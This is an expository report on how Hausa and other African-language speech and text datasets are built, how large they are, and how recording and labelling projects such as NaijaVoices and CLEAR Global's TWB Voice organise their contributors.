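# Data labelling and speech-data micro-work for AI in Hausa and other low-resource African languages

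## Hausa, speech data and the work of labelling

Software that recognises or produces Hausa speech is trained on recordings of Hausa speakers, paired with text that people wrote, read aloud or checked. Some of these people are paid a small sum per sentence, some earn a wage in an office, and some volunteer. A data worker is anyone paid to record, transcribe, label or check this material. A contributor is anyone who records speech for it, paid or unpaid. A speech corpus consists of the recordings, their transcripts and a few details about each speaker.

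### The language

Hausa belongs to the Chadic branch of the Afroasiatic family, which also includes Arabic and Amharic. Most of its speakers live in northern Nigeria and southern Niger, and Niger made it the official language in 2025. Trade and migration spread it to Ghana, Benin, Cameroon, Chad and Sudan, and people with different mother tongues use it to communicate across much of this area.

Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, estimates that Hausa has 58 million first-language and 36 million second-language speakers, with about 67 million of them in Nigeria and 22 million in Niger. *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Hausa language technology, gives much higher figures of 120 million first-language and 80 million second-language speakers. Ethnologue's estimate is safer because it is dated and broken down by country. Hausa is among the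 largest languages in Africa on either count.

Hausa has two scripts. Ajami, adapted from the Arabic alphabet, dates from the seventeenth century and has never had a single official standard. Boko, the Latin alphabet, is now the main script, and its official spelling dates from the 1930s, under British colonial rule. Boko has a few letters that English lacks. The hooked letters ɓ, ɗ and ƙ stand for consonants that speakers make with a movement of the larynx, and each contrasts with its plain counterpart. For example, *daidai* means "correct", while *ɗaiɗai* means "one by one". A fourth letter, ƴ, is standard in Niger, while Nigerian spelling uses 'y. Many second-language speakers pronounce the hooked consonants as plain b, d and k, so the contrast can be lost in speech as well as in writing.

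Ordinary Hausa spelling also leaves out tone and vowel length, which every native speaker hears. Hausa is a tonal language, so the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, and its vowels can be long or short. The written word *daga* may be "from", with short vowels and low tones, or "battle", with long vowels and high tones. *Baba* can mean father, mother or pal, depending on the tone. Readers work out the meaning from context. Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech (TTS), has to supply the tone and length missing from the text. Speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, has the opposite task, since it has to map words that sound different to the same spelling.

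Wali and Nisioi (2025) report in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* that people on social media commonly type plain letters instead of hooked ones, and join or split words. Either habit can change the meaning. For example, *Wannan ƴa ta ce* means "this is my daughter", but without the hook, *wannan ya ta ce* means "this is my elder sister".

### Why a language this large counts as low-resource

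In this report, a low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. Researchers use the term loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found 4,789 papers in the main archive of language-technology research that use this label or a similar one. The papers apply it to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

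The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well resourced it is. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated sentences available for each, then compared the scores with the number of speakers. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship between them. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would predict because institutions and enthusiasts put work into them. The index leaves out speech corpora, so it is better evidence about language resources in general than about recordings.

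In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers and sorted their reasons for calling languages low-resource into four kinds: political and economic standing; people and devices; artifacts such as data, tools and linguistic descriptions; and speakers' influence over what engineers build. Hausa is strong in some of these areas and weak in others. It has many speakers and a large press and radio, with the BBC and Deutsche Welle among its foreign broadcasters. Inuwa-Dutse (2021), in *The first large scale collection of diverse Hausa language datasets*, calls it well studied among sub-Saharan languages but low-resource for computing. Speech recognisers need hours of audio matched to text, so a grammar book is of little use to them. Much of the Hausa that people write online also has the spelling problems that Wali and Nisioi describe.

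"Low-resource" is also a relative term. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (Imam, Belay and colleagues, 2025) places Hausa among the better-supplied African languages, well ahead of Dagbani or Bambara. But the datasets it reviews cover 111 languages and hold only about 11,200 hours of speech in total, while a single English collection has 55,000 labelled hours.

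### From a prompt to a training example

The Hausa sentence *Abincin ba shi da daɗi*, "the food is not delicious", which Wali and Nisioi use to illustrate spelling errors, could enter TWB Voice, a recording platform that belongs to CLEAR Global, the non-profit behind Translators without Borders. The platform's first projects collected recordings in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic with volunteer linguists in northeast Nigeria. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* uses these projects as its worked example.

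Somebody first has to find or write the sentence. Suitable text was so scarce in the pilot that linguists wrote new prompts and altered old ones for all three languages. Copyright narrows the choice further in some projects. Mozilla Common Voice's *Community Playbook*, the handbook of a large public recording campaign, allows only sentences whose owners have given up all rights in them. A second person then reads the prompt before anyone records it. Software that extracts sentences from larger texts can produce one that is grammatical but unsuitable, and CLEAR Global's *4.4 Reviewing the sentences* mentions culturally sensitive content and words from another variety of the language. Catching a missing hook in our sentence also takes the least work at this stage.

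Next a contributor reads the prompt aloud from a screen. CLEAR Global's *5.1 Guidelines for recording* call for a quiet place, a moderate speed, a natural voice and a microphone at a sensible distance; a speaker who hesitates or breaks off should record the sentence again. Reading one sentence is a typical micro-task, a small unit of work that, when paid, is usually paid by the piece. Speakers in the pilot could listen to their recordings before submitting them, and up to three people could record the same prompt.

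Some projects have no platform of their own. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection for testing speech translation in Nigerian languages, university coordinators recruited speakers from their campuses, communities, friends and families. The speakers sent their recordings by Telegram. The Hausa readers came mostly from Kano. Each reader recorded 250 sentences, and the project collected three readings of each of its 6,000 sentences.

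Someone other than the speaker must then check the recording. Under CLEAR Global's *5.2 Guidelines for validation*, the checker approves a clear recording that matches the prompt and rejects one with missing words, loud noise, unclear speech, several voices or offensive language. Recordings that pass count towards a corpus's validated hours. In the Hausa pilot, contributors could check other people's work once they had recorded at least an hour and at least 80% of it had passed. Ratings by Language Leads, experienced linguists from the community, counted for more. According to CLEAR Global's *5.3 Language Leads and spot checking*, the Leads also drew random samples of recordings and ratings to see whether they met the standard.

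Under this arrangement, early ratings determine both which recordings pass and who gets to judge later ones. If the first checkers disliked a regional accent, speakers with that accent would have a harder time becoming checkers. This may or may not have happened in the pilot, but the random samples are partly meant to catch such bias.

In read speech, the speaker reads a prompt aloud, and the prompt becomes the transcript. This saves a great deal of labour, but it leaves the checker's approval as the only evidence that the recording matches the text. Any mistake in the prompt also carries over into the transcript. If a prompt said *dadi* instead of *daɗi*, a native speaker would probably still pronounce the word correctly, the checker would hear nothing wrong, and the misspelling would enter the corpus as the right answer. With spontaneous speech, a transcriber has to listen, type and decide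 how to spell each word, including the English ones when a speaker changes language mid-sentence (code-switching).

Project staff put the files into a common format, attach the speaker's self-reported dialect, age, gender and education, and publish the result under a licence. The sentence is now a training example, consisting of a sound file, its five-word transcript and a line about the speaker. During training, a program computes a transcript from the sound, compares it with the stored one and adjusts its internal numbers to make the stored one more likely next time. Developers hold back some recordings as a test set, which they use only to measure the model's performance. *NaijaS2ST* uses different speakers in its training and test data, so that a model cannot score well just by having learned a speaker's voice.

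Developers rarely train a Hausa speech recogniser from scratch. They usually take a model already trained on very large amounts of speech in many languages, such as OpenAI's Whisper or Meta's MMS, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on Hausa recordings. Imam and colleagues consider fine-tuning essential for making such models usable for African languages.

A speech synthesiser is trained to imitate one voice, so it needs a different kind of corpus from a recogniser. The pilot sought a wide range of speakers and dialects because a recogniser should be trained on many voices. CLEAR Global wanted a voice for Hajiya, a chatbot for people in crisis-hit parts of northeast Nigeria, after community members pointed out that people who read poorly found a text-only service hard to use. The name suggests a respected middle-aged woman, and the project chose voice artists for Hausa and Kanuri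 to match.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, or WER. An evaluator lines up the software's output with a correct reference transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), D the number of deletions (words the software missed) and I the number of insertions (words nobody said). N is the number of words in the reference. *Abincin ba shi da daɗi* has five words, so each error adds 20 percentage points. The outputs below are invented, except the third, which is the misspelling Wali and Nisioi give.

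| Output | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abincin ba shi da daɗi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| abincin ba shi da dadi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| abincin bashi da daɗi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| a bin cin bashi da da di | 4 | 0 | 2 | 120% |

The last line goes above 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while the software can add any number of words. Wali and Nisioi fine-tuned several models to correct misspelled Hausa text and also scored them by WER. One model reached 599% on texts from outside its training sources.

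The table also shows that the score follows meaning only loosely. The second output has lost a hook, which few Hausa readers would stumble over. In the third, the words *ba shi*, which help to make the sentence negative, have merged into *bashi*, "credit", so the sentence now means that food bought on credit is delicious. The fourth has the worst score by far, yet anyone who read it aloud would come close to the original. Spacing matters a good deal here. When Wali and Nisioi added errors to clean Hausa text to imitate those they had found on Twitter, the character error rate, which is the same calculation done letter by letter, was 8%, while the word error rate was 50%.

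Word error rate (WER) does not capture tone, at least when transcripts use ordinary spelling. A recogniser that mistakes *baba* "father" for *baba* "mother" still writes the same four letters, so its score is unaffected. Imam and colleagues make a related criticism of the whole field. Nearly everyone reports WER, they note, and few use measures that register tone marks, partly because few corpora contain any.

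### Who pays, and who judges the work

The steps from prompt to training example are much the same whoever runs them, but there are four main ways of arranging the money and authority.

A crowdwork platform is a website or app that distributes micro-tasks to many people, whom it treats as independent contractors. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. A client posts the tasks, sets a price for each, and pays workers through the platform. The client also decides whether the work is acceptable. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for work it rejects, and critics have long pointed out that little prevents the client from using that work anyway.

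When a technology company outsources data work, it pays a firm under a contract, and the firm employs and pays the workers, who often sit together in an office. The client company generally sets the instructions and the accuracy it expects, and the firm's supervisors apply them day to day. A worker who disagrees with a ruling deals with a supervisor and may never have contact with the client.

In a commissioned community project, a company, foundation or other funder supports a university, non-profit or local group, which finds and rewards the contributors. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of this kind, which Google built with African universities and other partners. The community can also be more than a supplier. *The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, The NaijaVoices Community and colleagues, 2025), which describes a corpus of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, lists the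 community itself as an author. The organisers write the rules for acceptable recordings, within the terms agreed with the funder, and speakers of the language apply them, as the Language Leads did for CLEAR Global.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice as a volunteer campaign and doesn't pay contributors. People donate recordings, other volunteers check them, and anyone may use the resulting dataset. The campaign's organisers set the guidelines, but there is no client who can withhold payment.

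The word "volunteer" in a dataset's documentation is weak evidence that nobody was paid. The linguists in CLEAR Global's Hausa pilot were volunteers, but under the organisation's *6.6 Recognition*, contributors collect points that earn them certificates and, past certain thresholds, money. CLEAR Global also recommends giving contributors mobile data, because uploading recordings uses a lot of it. The *NaijaS2ST* team likewise calls its readers volunteers.

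The term "microwork" has also been applied to more than one of these arrangements. Leila Janah coined it in 2008 for the model of her non-profit, Samasource, which broke large digital jobs into small tasks and gave them to people in poor countries so they could earn a living. In an early partnership with the crowdwork company CrowdFlower, Samasource brought such tasks to refugees in the Dadaab camps in Kenya. It later became Sama, a commercial outsourcing firm with office-based employees, while "microwork" came to be used generally for piecework on platforms.

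## How much Hausa speech and text data exists

Public corpora hold about 850 hours of Hausa speech with matching text, just over 600 of them from one project, NaijaVoices. This total is the sum of the figures publishers report. It excludes African Next Voices, a large new collection whose announced size is a combined total for 18 languages.

Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Voice of a Continent*, report a slightly higher figure of 908 hours of Hausa. They gathered all the public speech data they could find for African languages, 8,605 hours from 26 sources, seven of which include Hausa. About 708 of the Hausa hours come with text. The other 200 are mostly news broadcasts and YouTube audio, which can help train software to tell one language from another but cannot be used to teach a speech recogniser how words are written. The inventory also omits several of the smaller corpora below.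 Imam and colleagues also found Hausa in seven datasets, but they may not be the same seven.

### The main speech corpora

GlobalPhone, the oldest of them, dates from 2010 and contains recordings of Hausa speakers in Cameroon reading newspaper articles aloud. Published figures for its size differ by a factor of three. Appen's *Hausa scripted microphone*, a sales listing from a data company, gives 20 hours. Muhammad and colleagues report 8 hours 44 minutes from 102 speakers, and Emezue and colleagues report 6.6 hours from 82 speakers. The lowest figure may cover only the recordings meant for training, but neither paper supports Appen's 20 hours.

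Common Voice's Hausa dataset grew by only about two hours between versions 9.0 and 24.0. Version 9.0 had 10.47 hours, according to MFA's *Common Voice Hausa v9.0*, a page for users of a program that aligns speech with text. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* (2025) has 12.62 hours, made up of 10,447 clips from 60 speakers, and volunteers have validated 4.22 of those hours. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* had 159 fewer clips, from 59 speakers, and lists a rounded total of 13 hours, with 4.1 validated. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* for version 26.0, from 2026, does not include Hausa among the eight fastest-growing languages.

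Before NaijaVoices, the largest of these corpora was BibleTTS (2022), with nearly 87 hours of a single speaker reading the Bible in a studio. Most Hausa people are Muslims, so a synthesiser trained on it learns from a text that few of its likely users read. FLEURS (2022), which researchers often use to test models, consists of sentences translated from English and read aloud. According to Diack and colleagues, it covers 102 languages with about 12 hours each, but Emezue and colleagues report 54.5 hours for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba combined, an average of about 18 each. *Development of Hausa dataset a baseline for speech recognition* (Ibrahim, Boukar and Suleiman, 2022) describes 47 hours of read speech from Nile University of Nigeria. The recordings are cut into pieces of one or two words, which probably makes them less useful for recognising whole sentences.

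The Hausa part of NaijaVoices (2025) has 605 hours of speech from 1,879 speakers, who read 218,000 different sentences. A team of 48 writers per language wrote these sentences from scratch on 100 themes, such as traditional ways of counting. Across Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, about two thirds of the speakers are between 18 and 29, a quarter are between 6 and 17, and only 8% are 30 or older. Women and girls make up 58%.

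CLEAR Global's *TWB Voice 1.0*, recorded on the platform described earlier, has 111 hours of read speech in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic, roughly half of it in Hausa. For speech synthesis, CLEAR Global offers about ten hours of Hausa spoken by one woman. It also lists a dataset of software-generated speech, which is not included in the 850 hours.

WAXAL can look like a much bigger source of Hausa than it is. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* names Hausa among its languages and announces over 11,000 hours of speech. But Hausa is only in the part meant for speech synthesis, for which four men and four women recorded 13.11 hours in a studio. The much larger part meant for speech recognition, in which people describe pictures in their own words, covers 19 other languages. Diack and colleagues' paper also gives bigger totals than Google's announcement:

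| WAXAL as a whole | Google's announcement | Diack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 21 | 27 |
| All speech for recognition | over 11,000 hours (whole collection) | over 14,100 hours |
| Transcribed speech for recognition | about 1,250 hours | about 2,340 hours |
| Studio speech for synthesis | over 20 hours | about 247 hours |

The collection may have grown between the two, but that seems unlikely to explain the last row, since Igbo alone has over 20 hours of studio speech in the paper.

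African Next Voices could add more Hausa than all the small corpora combined. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reported 9,000 hours of open recordings in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. That averages 500 hours per language, but such collections are seldom evenly split. Meta and the Gates Foundation supported the project, and Meta's paper *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes the project's eventual goal as tens of thousands of hours for up to 20 languages. Neither source gives a figure for Hausa.

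Several smaller sets appeared in 2026. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Hausa-TTS-Dataset* has 5 hours 25 minutes of speech from one speaker of the Kano dialect. *NaijaS2ST*, the speech-translation collection, has 18,000 Hausa recordings by 72 readers. *AfriSwitch* collects mixed-language speech from YouTube and podcasts, and covers Hausa among other languages. For *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, ten volunteers recorded medical Hausa.

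| Corpus | Year | Hausa hours | Hausa speakers | Speech | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalPhone | 2010 | 6.6 to 20, depending on the source | 82 or 102 | read news | for sale |
| Nile University | 2021–22 | 47 | – | read | public |
| BibleTTS | 2022 | 87 | 1 | read Bible | public |
| FLEURS | 2022 | about 12 | about 3 | read, translated | public |
| NaijaVoices | 2025 | 605 | 1,879 | read | public, non-commercial |
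| Common Voice 24.0 | 2025 | 12.6 (4.2 validated) | 60 | read | public |
| African Next Voices | 2025 | part of 9,000 in 18 languages | – | conversation, according to Semafor | public |
| TWB Voice 1.0 | – | about half of 111 | – | read | public |
| TWB Hausa voice for synthesis | – | about 10 | 1 | read | public, after sharing contact details |
| WAXAL, synthesis part | 2026 | 13 | 8 | read, studio | public |
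| Hausa-TTS-Dataset | 2026 | 5.4 | 1 | read | research only |

### What the hours contain

Sources can report different sizes for the same corpus. Elmadany and colleagues list Common Voice at 3.8 Hausa hours, close to the validated amount, while Mozilla's headline figure is three times that. An unvalidated clip may be good, and often the only problem is that too few volunteers have listened to it. But about two thirds of the Hausa clips are unvalidated, so a developer has to choose between a very small corpus and a larger one that nobody has fully checked.

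An hour of recording also contains less than an hour of speech. Emezue and colleagues measured how far the speech in NaijaVoices stands out from background noise, and about 65% of the recordings got the top score of 100. They explain that a score of 100 means a recording has a lot of silence relative to speech, though they also take the result as a sign of clean audio. Some faulty files clearly got past the checks as well. The average Hausa clip lasts about three seconds, but the shortest lasts 0.06 seconds, too short for even one word, and the longest lasts 22 minutes.

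Much of the speech repeats the same sentences. Emezue and colleagues write that two people recorded each sentence in NaijaVoices, but their totals of 1.9 million recordings and 645,000 sentences give an average of nearly three recordings per sentence. Repetition helps train a recogniser to cope with different voices but adds no new words, so 605 hours of NaijaVoices contain much less varied Hausa than 605 hours of conversation would. The Hausa-TTS-Dataset also has two folders with almost the same name, the same 47 clips and the same running time, and its published total counts both.

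A few speakers can supply a large share of the recordings. In NaijaVoices, about 105 people, or 2% of the speakers, produced nearly a third of the material across the three languages, to provide long recordings of some voices for speech synthesis. In Common Voice, speakers in their thirties account for 65% of the Hausa clips. There are only 60 Hausa contributors, so a handful of volunteers could have recorded them.

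The recordings also cover Hausa-speaking areas unevenly. The Institute of African Digital Humanities lists more than a dozen Hausa dialects but recorded only the Kano dialect, on which standard Hausa is based. Most of the *NaijaS2ST* readers also came from Kano, whereas eight of the ten medical volunteers came from Nigeria's north-east. NaijaVoices recruited speakers in every region of Nigeria. These projects did little recruiting in Niger.

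The biggest gap is in spontaneous speech. Nearly all the transcribed hours in the table are read speech, which has few of the hesitations, interruptions and switches into English that are common in phone calls. WAXAL's picture descriptions are spontaneous, but they don't include Hausa. *AfriSwitch* contains natural mixed-language speech, but it is a benchmark, meant mainly for testing recognisers. If the Hausa part of African Next Voices turns out to be large and conversational, it will matter more than its hours alone suggest because it will help fill this gap.

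### Labelled text

Language software also needs text that people have labelled, for instance by marking a tweet as positive or negative. Muhammad and colleagues review the Hausa collections, and the table lists the main ones for which they report a size.

| Task | Amount of Hausa | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 32,923 descriptions | English, machine-translated, then corrected by people |
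| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | about 30,000 tweets | Twitter |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 2,720 sentences, then 8,165 in a second set | Voice of America; Kano Focus and Freedom Radio |
| Answering questions about images | 6,022 question-answer pairs | English, translated by people |
| News translation | 5,898 sentences | the Khamenei corpus |
| Telling real news from fake | 2,600 articles | news on six topics, including health and politics |
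| Marking parts of speech | 1,504 sentences | Kano Focus and Freedom Radio |
| Answering general questions | 1,171 questions | Wikipedia and questions written for the set |
| Detecting threats | 801 posts | Facebook and Twitter |

Some of these sets are large enough to train a model, such as the 30,000 labelled tweets that appeared in 2022. Before then, one study of Hausa sentiment had relied on about 200, which Muhammad and colleagues call grossly inadequate. Other sets are big enough only for a rough test. The question-answering collection, for example, has 435 training examples, and the rest are reserved for development and testing.

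Muhammad and colleagues contradict themselves on hate speech. They describe the set of 801 threatening posts as the only Hausa work on toxic language, yet their introduction credits a separate hate-speech dataset from 2025. They also mention a collection in 29 languages, including Hausa, that labels the strength of six emotions, such as anger and joy. They don't say how much Hausa the 2025 dataset or the emotion collection contains. There is also a Hausa dataset labelled by news topic.

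The two largest sources of original Hausa in the table are Twitter and news sites. The tweets are informal and have the spelling habits described earlier, while the news is edited prose. Neither source contains much of the language people use in clinics, in markets or on farms.

Much of the remaining text is translated or religious. Both image collections were translated from English descriptions of pictures or questions about them, so their Hausa covers what the English writers noticed. One early translation system was trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications in many languages. The Khamenei corpus comes from the website of Iran's Ali Khamenei. Emezue and colleagues observe that most online text in African languages is biblical or translated from Western material, which is why NaijaVoices commissioned new sentences.

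Speech datasets have the same imbalance because speakers record them by reading existing text aloud. BibleTTS and FLEURS are both recordings of translated text. The Hausa-TTS-Dataset uses encyclopaedic articles, and its sample lines describe a Finnish company in Espoo. A synthetic voice trained on this material may pronounce Hausa well but have had little training on the names and phrases people use every day in Kano.

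Unlabelled text is easier to find. The GlobalPhone team collected about eight million words from Hausa websites for its speech recogniser, but less than nine hours of speech. A recogniser can use such text to learn which words tend to follow one another.

### Hausa beside other languages

English has far more speech data than Hausa. Imam and colleagues cite a single English collection of 55,000 labelled hours, about 65 times the Hausa total. The gap is wider in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* (2025), where the English download is 86.83 gigabytes, about 350 times the size of the 250-megabyte Hausa download. File size is only a rough guide to hours, but no plausible difference in recording quality would close a gap that large.

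Pashto is a more useful comparison because it is also widely spoken, with more than 60 million speakers, and long had little open speech data. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, found that the amount of Pashto in Common Voice grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in version 24.0. That release has 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025), an average of 135 hours per language. Hausa has fewer than 13 hours. Volunteers for both languages had access to the same website, so the website cannot explain why Hausa has so little. Organised recruitment is more likely to explain the difference, since the big Hausa recruitment drives were for other projects.

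Hausa has a lot of speech data for an African language, but little per speaker. Elmadany and colleagues count 908 hours for Hausa, which has 94 million speakers according to Ethnologue, or fewer than 10 hours per million speakers. Swati, a language of southern Africa with 4.7 million speakers, has 307 hours, or about 65 per million. Nigerian Pidgin has far less, with about 13 minutes of public audio in their inventory for some 120 million people. Elmadany and colleagues attribute such differences largely to where funders and institutions chose to run collection projects. The Hausa figures support this, since without NaijaVoices the public total would fall from about 850 hours to about 250.

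### Privately held recordings

In *Real-World, Localized Hausa Voice Datasets for AI Training*, the company GeoPoll advertises over 50,000 hours of Hausa from more than 30,000 speakers in Nigeria and Niger, all taken from telephone interviews. This would be nearly 60 times the public total and roughly as much as that large English collection. It would also be spontaneous speech, which public corpora lack.

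Outsiders cannot check the claim because GeoPoll publishes no list of files to count, though it invites prospective customers to ask for samples. Its own figures are also inconsistent. GeoPoll's *Access over 1 million hours of transcribed recordings from across Africa* lists 36,294 Hausa hours for Nigeria and 29,498.5 for Niger, nearly 66,000 in all. The same list gives exactly 50 hours for many smaller languages, which looks more like a default entry than a measurement.

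GeoPoll runs telephone surveys, so it quite plausibly has a great deal of recorded Hausa. Its claim that human linguists have transcribed every recording and marked who is speaking is harder to believe. Transcribing an hour of conversation commonly takes four hours or more, so the 50,000 hours in Hausa alone would have kept 100 people busy full-time for about a year. The company may have done this, or it may mean that it transcribes recordings when a customer orders them, in which case a developer who needs data now would have to wait for the transcripts.

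*Hausa Data Services for AI*, from the vendor Andovar, advertises Hausa speech ranging from scripted prompts to spontaneous dialogue. Because Andovar also offers custom data, a customer would have to ask how much of this speech already exists.

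## How recording projects organise the work

NaijaVoices produced about 70% of the publicly available Hausa speech data, so its working methods largely determine what developers have to train on. Its organisers and those of several similar projects have published accounts of who did what, in what order and under whose supervision. These accounts come from the people running the projects, so they are better evidence of procedure than of what the work was like for contributors.

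### NaijaVoices, step by step

The work began with writing. The organisers and three language supervisors chose the 100 themes in a brainstorming session and gave each a description and examples. Emezue and colleagues then asked each of the 144 writers, 48 per language, for 48 sentences per theme. The sentences had to vary in tense and form and include commands, questions and exclamations. For the counting theme, writers consulted elders and old written sources.

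That comes to 4,800 sentences per writer and 230,400 for Hausa. The finished dataset has about 218,000 different Hausa sentences, or 95% of the quota. The other 5% could have been duplicates or rejected sentences. Emezue and colleagues don't report how long the writing took. At two minutes per sentence, each writer would have needed 160 hours, or four full working weeks.

Two reviewers read each batch, and the writers had to correct the errors the reviewers found. Supervisors helped settle harder cases, such as a new word with no established equivalent in the language.

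For the recording stage, the project sought facilitators with technical skills, good pronunciation, the means to travel and a good reputation where they lived. After training in recording, consent and research ethics, each facilitator looked for speakers in their own community, explained the project and answered questions. When someone agreed to take part, the facilitator guided them through their assigned sentences on the project's recording app and listened for mispronounced words. The procedure had online and offline versions. Separate reviewers later checked a random sample of recordings from each facilitator's speakers, mainly to monitor the facilitators.

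The project reached over 5,000 speakers across Nigeria in three months, or nearly 60 a day. Emezue and colleagues don't say how many facilitators they hired, but a few dozen could have kept up that pace if each speaker took an hour or two.

There were two recording phases, and they asked for very different amounts of work:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, all three languages | about 5,220 | about 105 |
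| Sentences per speaker | 240 | at least 6,000 |
| Expected audio per speaker, at 3.5 seconds a sentence | 14 minutes | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Reported hours in total | 1,269 | 598 |
| Reported audio per speaker | 14.6 minutes | 5.7 hours |

The expected and reported amounts agree closely, which suggests that the project ran as described. However, the two phases add up to 1,867.5 hours, 29 more than the published dataset, perhaps because the team discarded some recordings. They also add up to about 130 fewer speakers than the dataset has, which discarded recordings cannot explain.

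Recording takes longer than the length of the audio suggests. A speaker has to read the sentence silently, start the recording, say the sentence, sometimes repeat it, and go to the next one. If that took 15 seconds per sentence, a speaker would have worked for an hour in phase 1 and at least 25 hours in phase 2. Phase 2 was closer to a short-term job, although Emezue and colleagues call the speakers in both phases "voice donors".

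### Finding enough to read

Most projects cannot commission 200,000 sentences per language and have to start with whatever text they can find. For its pilot in northeast Nigeria, CLEAR Global found only about 1,500 usable sentences in Shuwa Arabic, according to its *Designing your project*. Even if each were read three times and were as long as the sentences in NaijaVoices, they would yield only about four and a half hours of speech. The target was 50 to 100 hours per language within a 13-month project, and even 50 hours would have taken about 17,000 such sentences, each read three times.

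Linguists wrote more prompts, but Shuwa Arabic still ended far below its target. CLEAR Global's *TWB Voice* reports about 15 hours for Shuwa Arabic, compared with 58 for Hausa and 52 for Kanuri. Prompts may not have been the only problem, since Shuwa Arabic could also have had fewer contributors. Hausa and Kanuri also got 10 hours each for speech synthesis, the planned minimum. CLEAR Global describes the recordings as conversational, but people read most or all of them from prompts, so they are not a reliable source of spontaneous Hausa.

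Copyright and spelling cause further delays. In September 2024 the Institute of African Digital Humanities held a six-day recording camp in Yaoundé, Cameroon, for speakers of 31 African languages, though not Hausa. Ngue Um, Tyers and colleagues report in *Speech Technologies Datasets for African Under-Served Languages* (2025) that each language team had to supply at least 1,000 copyright-free sentences, none of them from the Bible. Several teams sent in Bible verses anyway. When the organisers asked them for new sentences, some teams dropped out and others fell far behind.

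The camp used Mozilla's Common Voice website, which allows only one version of each language. Tupuri has two dialects with slightly different spellings, so the organisers had to pool the sentences. Hausa has a milder version of this problem, since its spelling differs slightly between Niger and Nigeria.

Text that software gathers from the web is cheaper, but it can introduce errors that nobody notices during recording. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part of African Next Voices, which took its scripted prompts from sources such as a farming magazine, a government publication and Wikipedia. At least one Zulu speaker was given an English prompt and translated part of it into Zulu while reading aloud, but the stored transcript stayed in English. A facilitator sitting beside the speaker would probably have noticed the mismatch.

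The South African project also used open questions, such as one asking people to name their favourite fruit and explain the choice. Teams of about three people per language wrote at least 2,000 of these directly in their own language.

For the speech-recognition part of WAXAL, its African partners showed people pictures instead of text, covering at least 50 topics, and asked them to describe what they saw for at least 15 seconds. This saves the cost of writing prompts and lets people who cannot read take part. But someone then has to type out every word, and Diack and colleagues report that the partners transcribed only 10–17% of the audio. If each hour of speech takes four hours to transcribe, the existing transcripts took around 9,400 hours of work, and the remaining 11,760 hours of audio would take another 47,000, or about 25 years for one full-time transcriber.

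Five African organisations ran the collection between January 2021 and March 2024: Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana, Digital Umuganda in Rwanda, and two companies, Media Trust and Loud and Clear. Media Trust, a Nigerian newspaper publisher, handled five languages in the studio part. Hausa was probably one of them, and it is absent from the picture descriptions.

### Supervision and scale

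Emezue and colleagues present their facilitators as a compromise between two older methods, recording booths and apps. Staff can supervise every speaker in a booth, but speakers have to travel there and record one at a time, so booth projects tend to collect tens of hours of speech. An app lets thousands of people record at once, but each has to understand the guidelines, judge the sound quality and pronounce the words correctly without help.

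CLEAR Global's pilot followed the app model and did most of its checking after recording. On its website, CLEAR Global credits 135 contributors with just over 111 hours of recordings for speech recognition. That is an average of 49 minutes each, less than the hour they had to record before they could rate other people's recordings. CLEAR Global's *Creating a work plan for voice data collection* reports that the pilot had few raters for the number of people recording, and that checking took longer than planned. A lower threshold would have produced more raters, but they would have had less experience.

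Recording by app still required staff. CLEAR Global's *Building your team* lists a community lead, three Language Leads, a computational linguist, platform developers, a data protection lead, two project managers and a monitoring and evaluation specialist. If nobody held two posts, that is at least eleven people, or one for every dozen contributors, not counting finance and logistics staff. Most of the listed team worked remotely.

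The Language Leads still had too much to do at times. Besides their linguistic work, they handled contributors' questions. CLEAR Global would now separate the linguistic work from the community work and train contributors to take on some of the organising.

The South African project partly supervised contributors through software. Applicants recorded a short voice sample and had to pass identity and face checks, which the organisers introduced to reduce fraud. Most contributors then recorded at home on a custom platform called TalkTag, which tested the microphone and background noise before each session. Sessions could last no more than 20 minutes, to protect people's voices.

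Marivate and colleagues write that each person contributed about an hour. This is true of the four largest language groups. The 482 Zulu speakers, for example, recorded 503 hours. But the 198 Xitsonga speakers recorded 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each, and the averages for Tshivenda and isiNdebele are almost as high. When a project sets similar hour targets for each language but recruits different numbers of speakers, people in the smaller groups have to record more.

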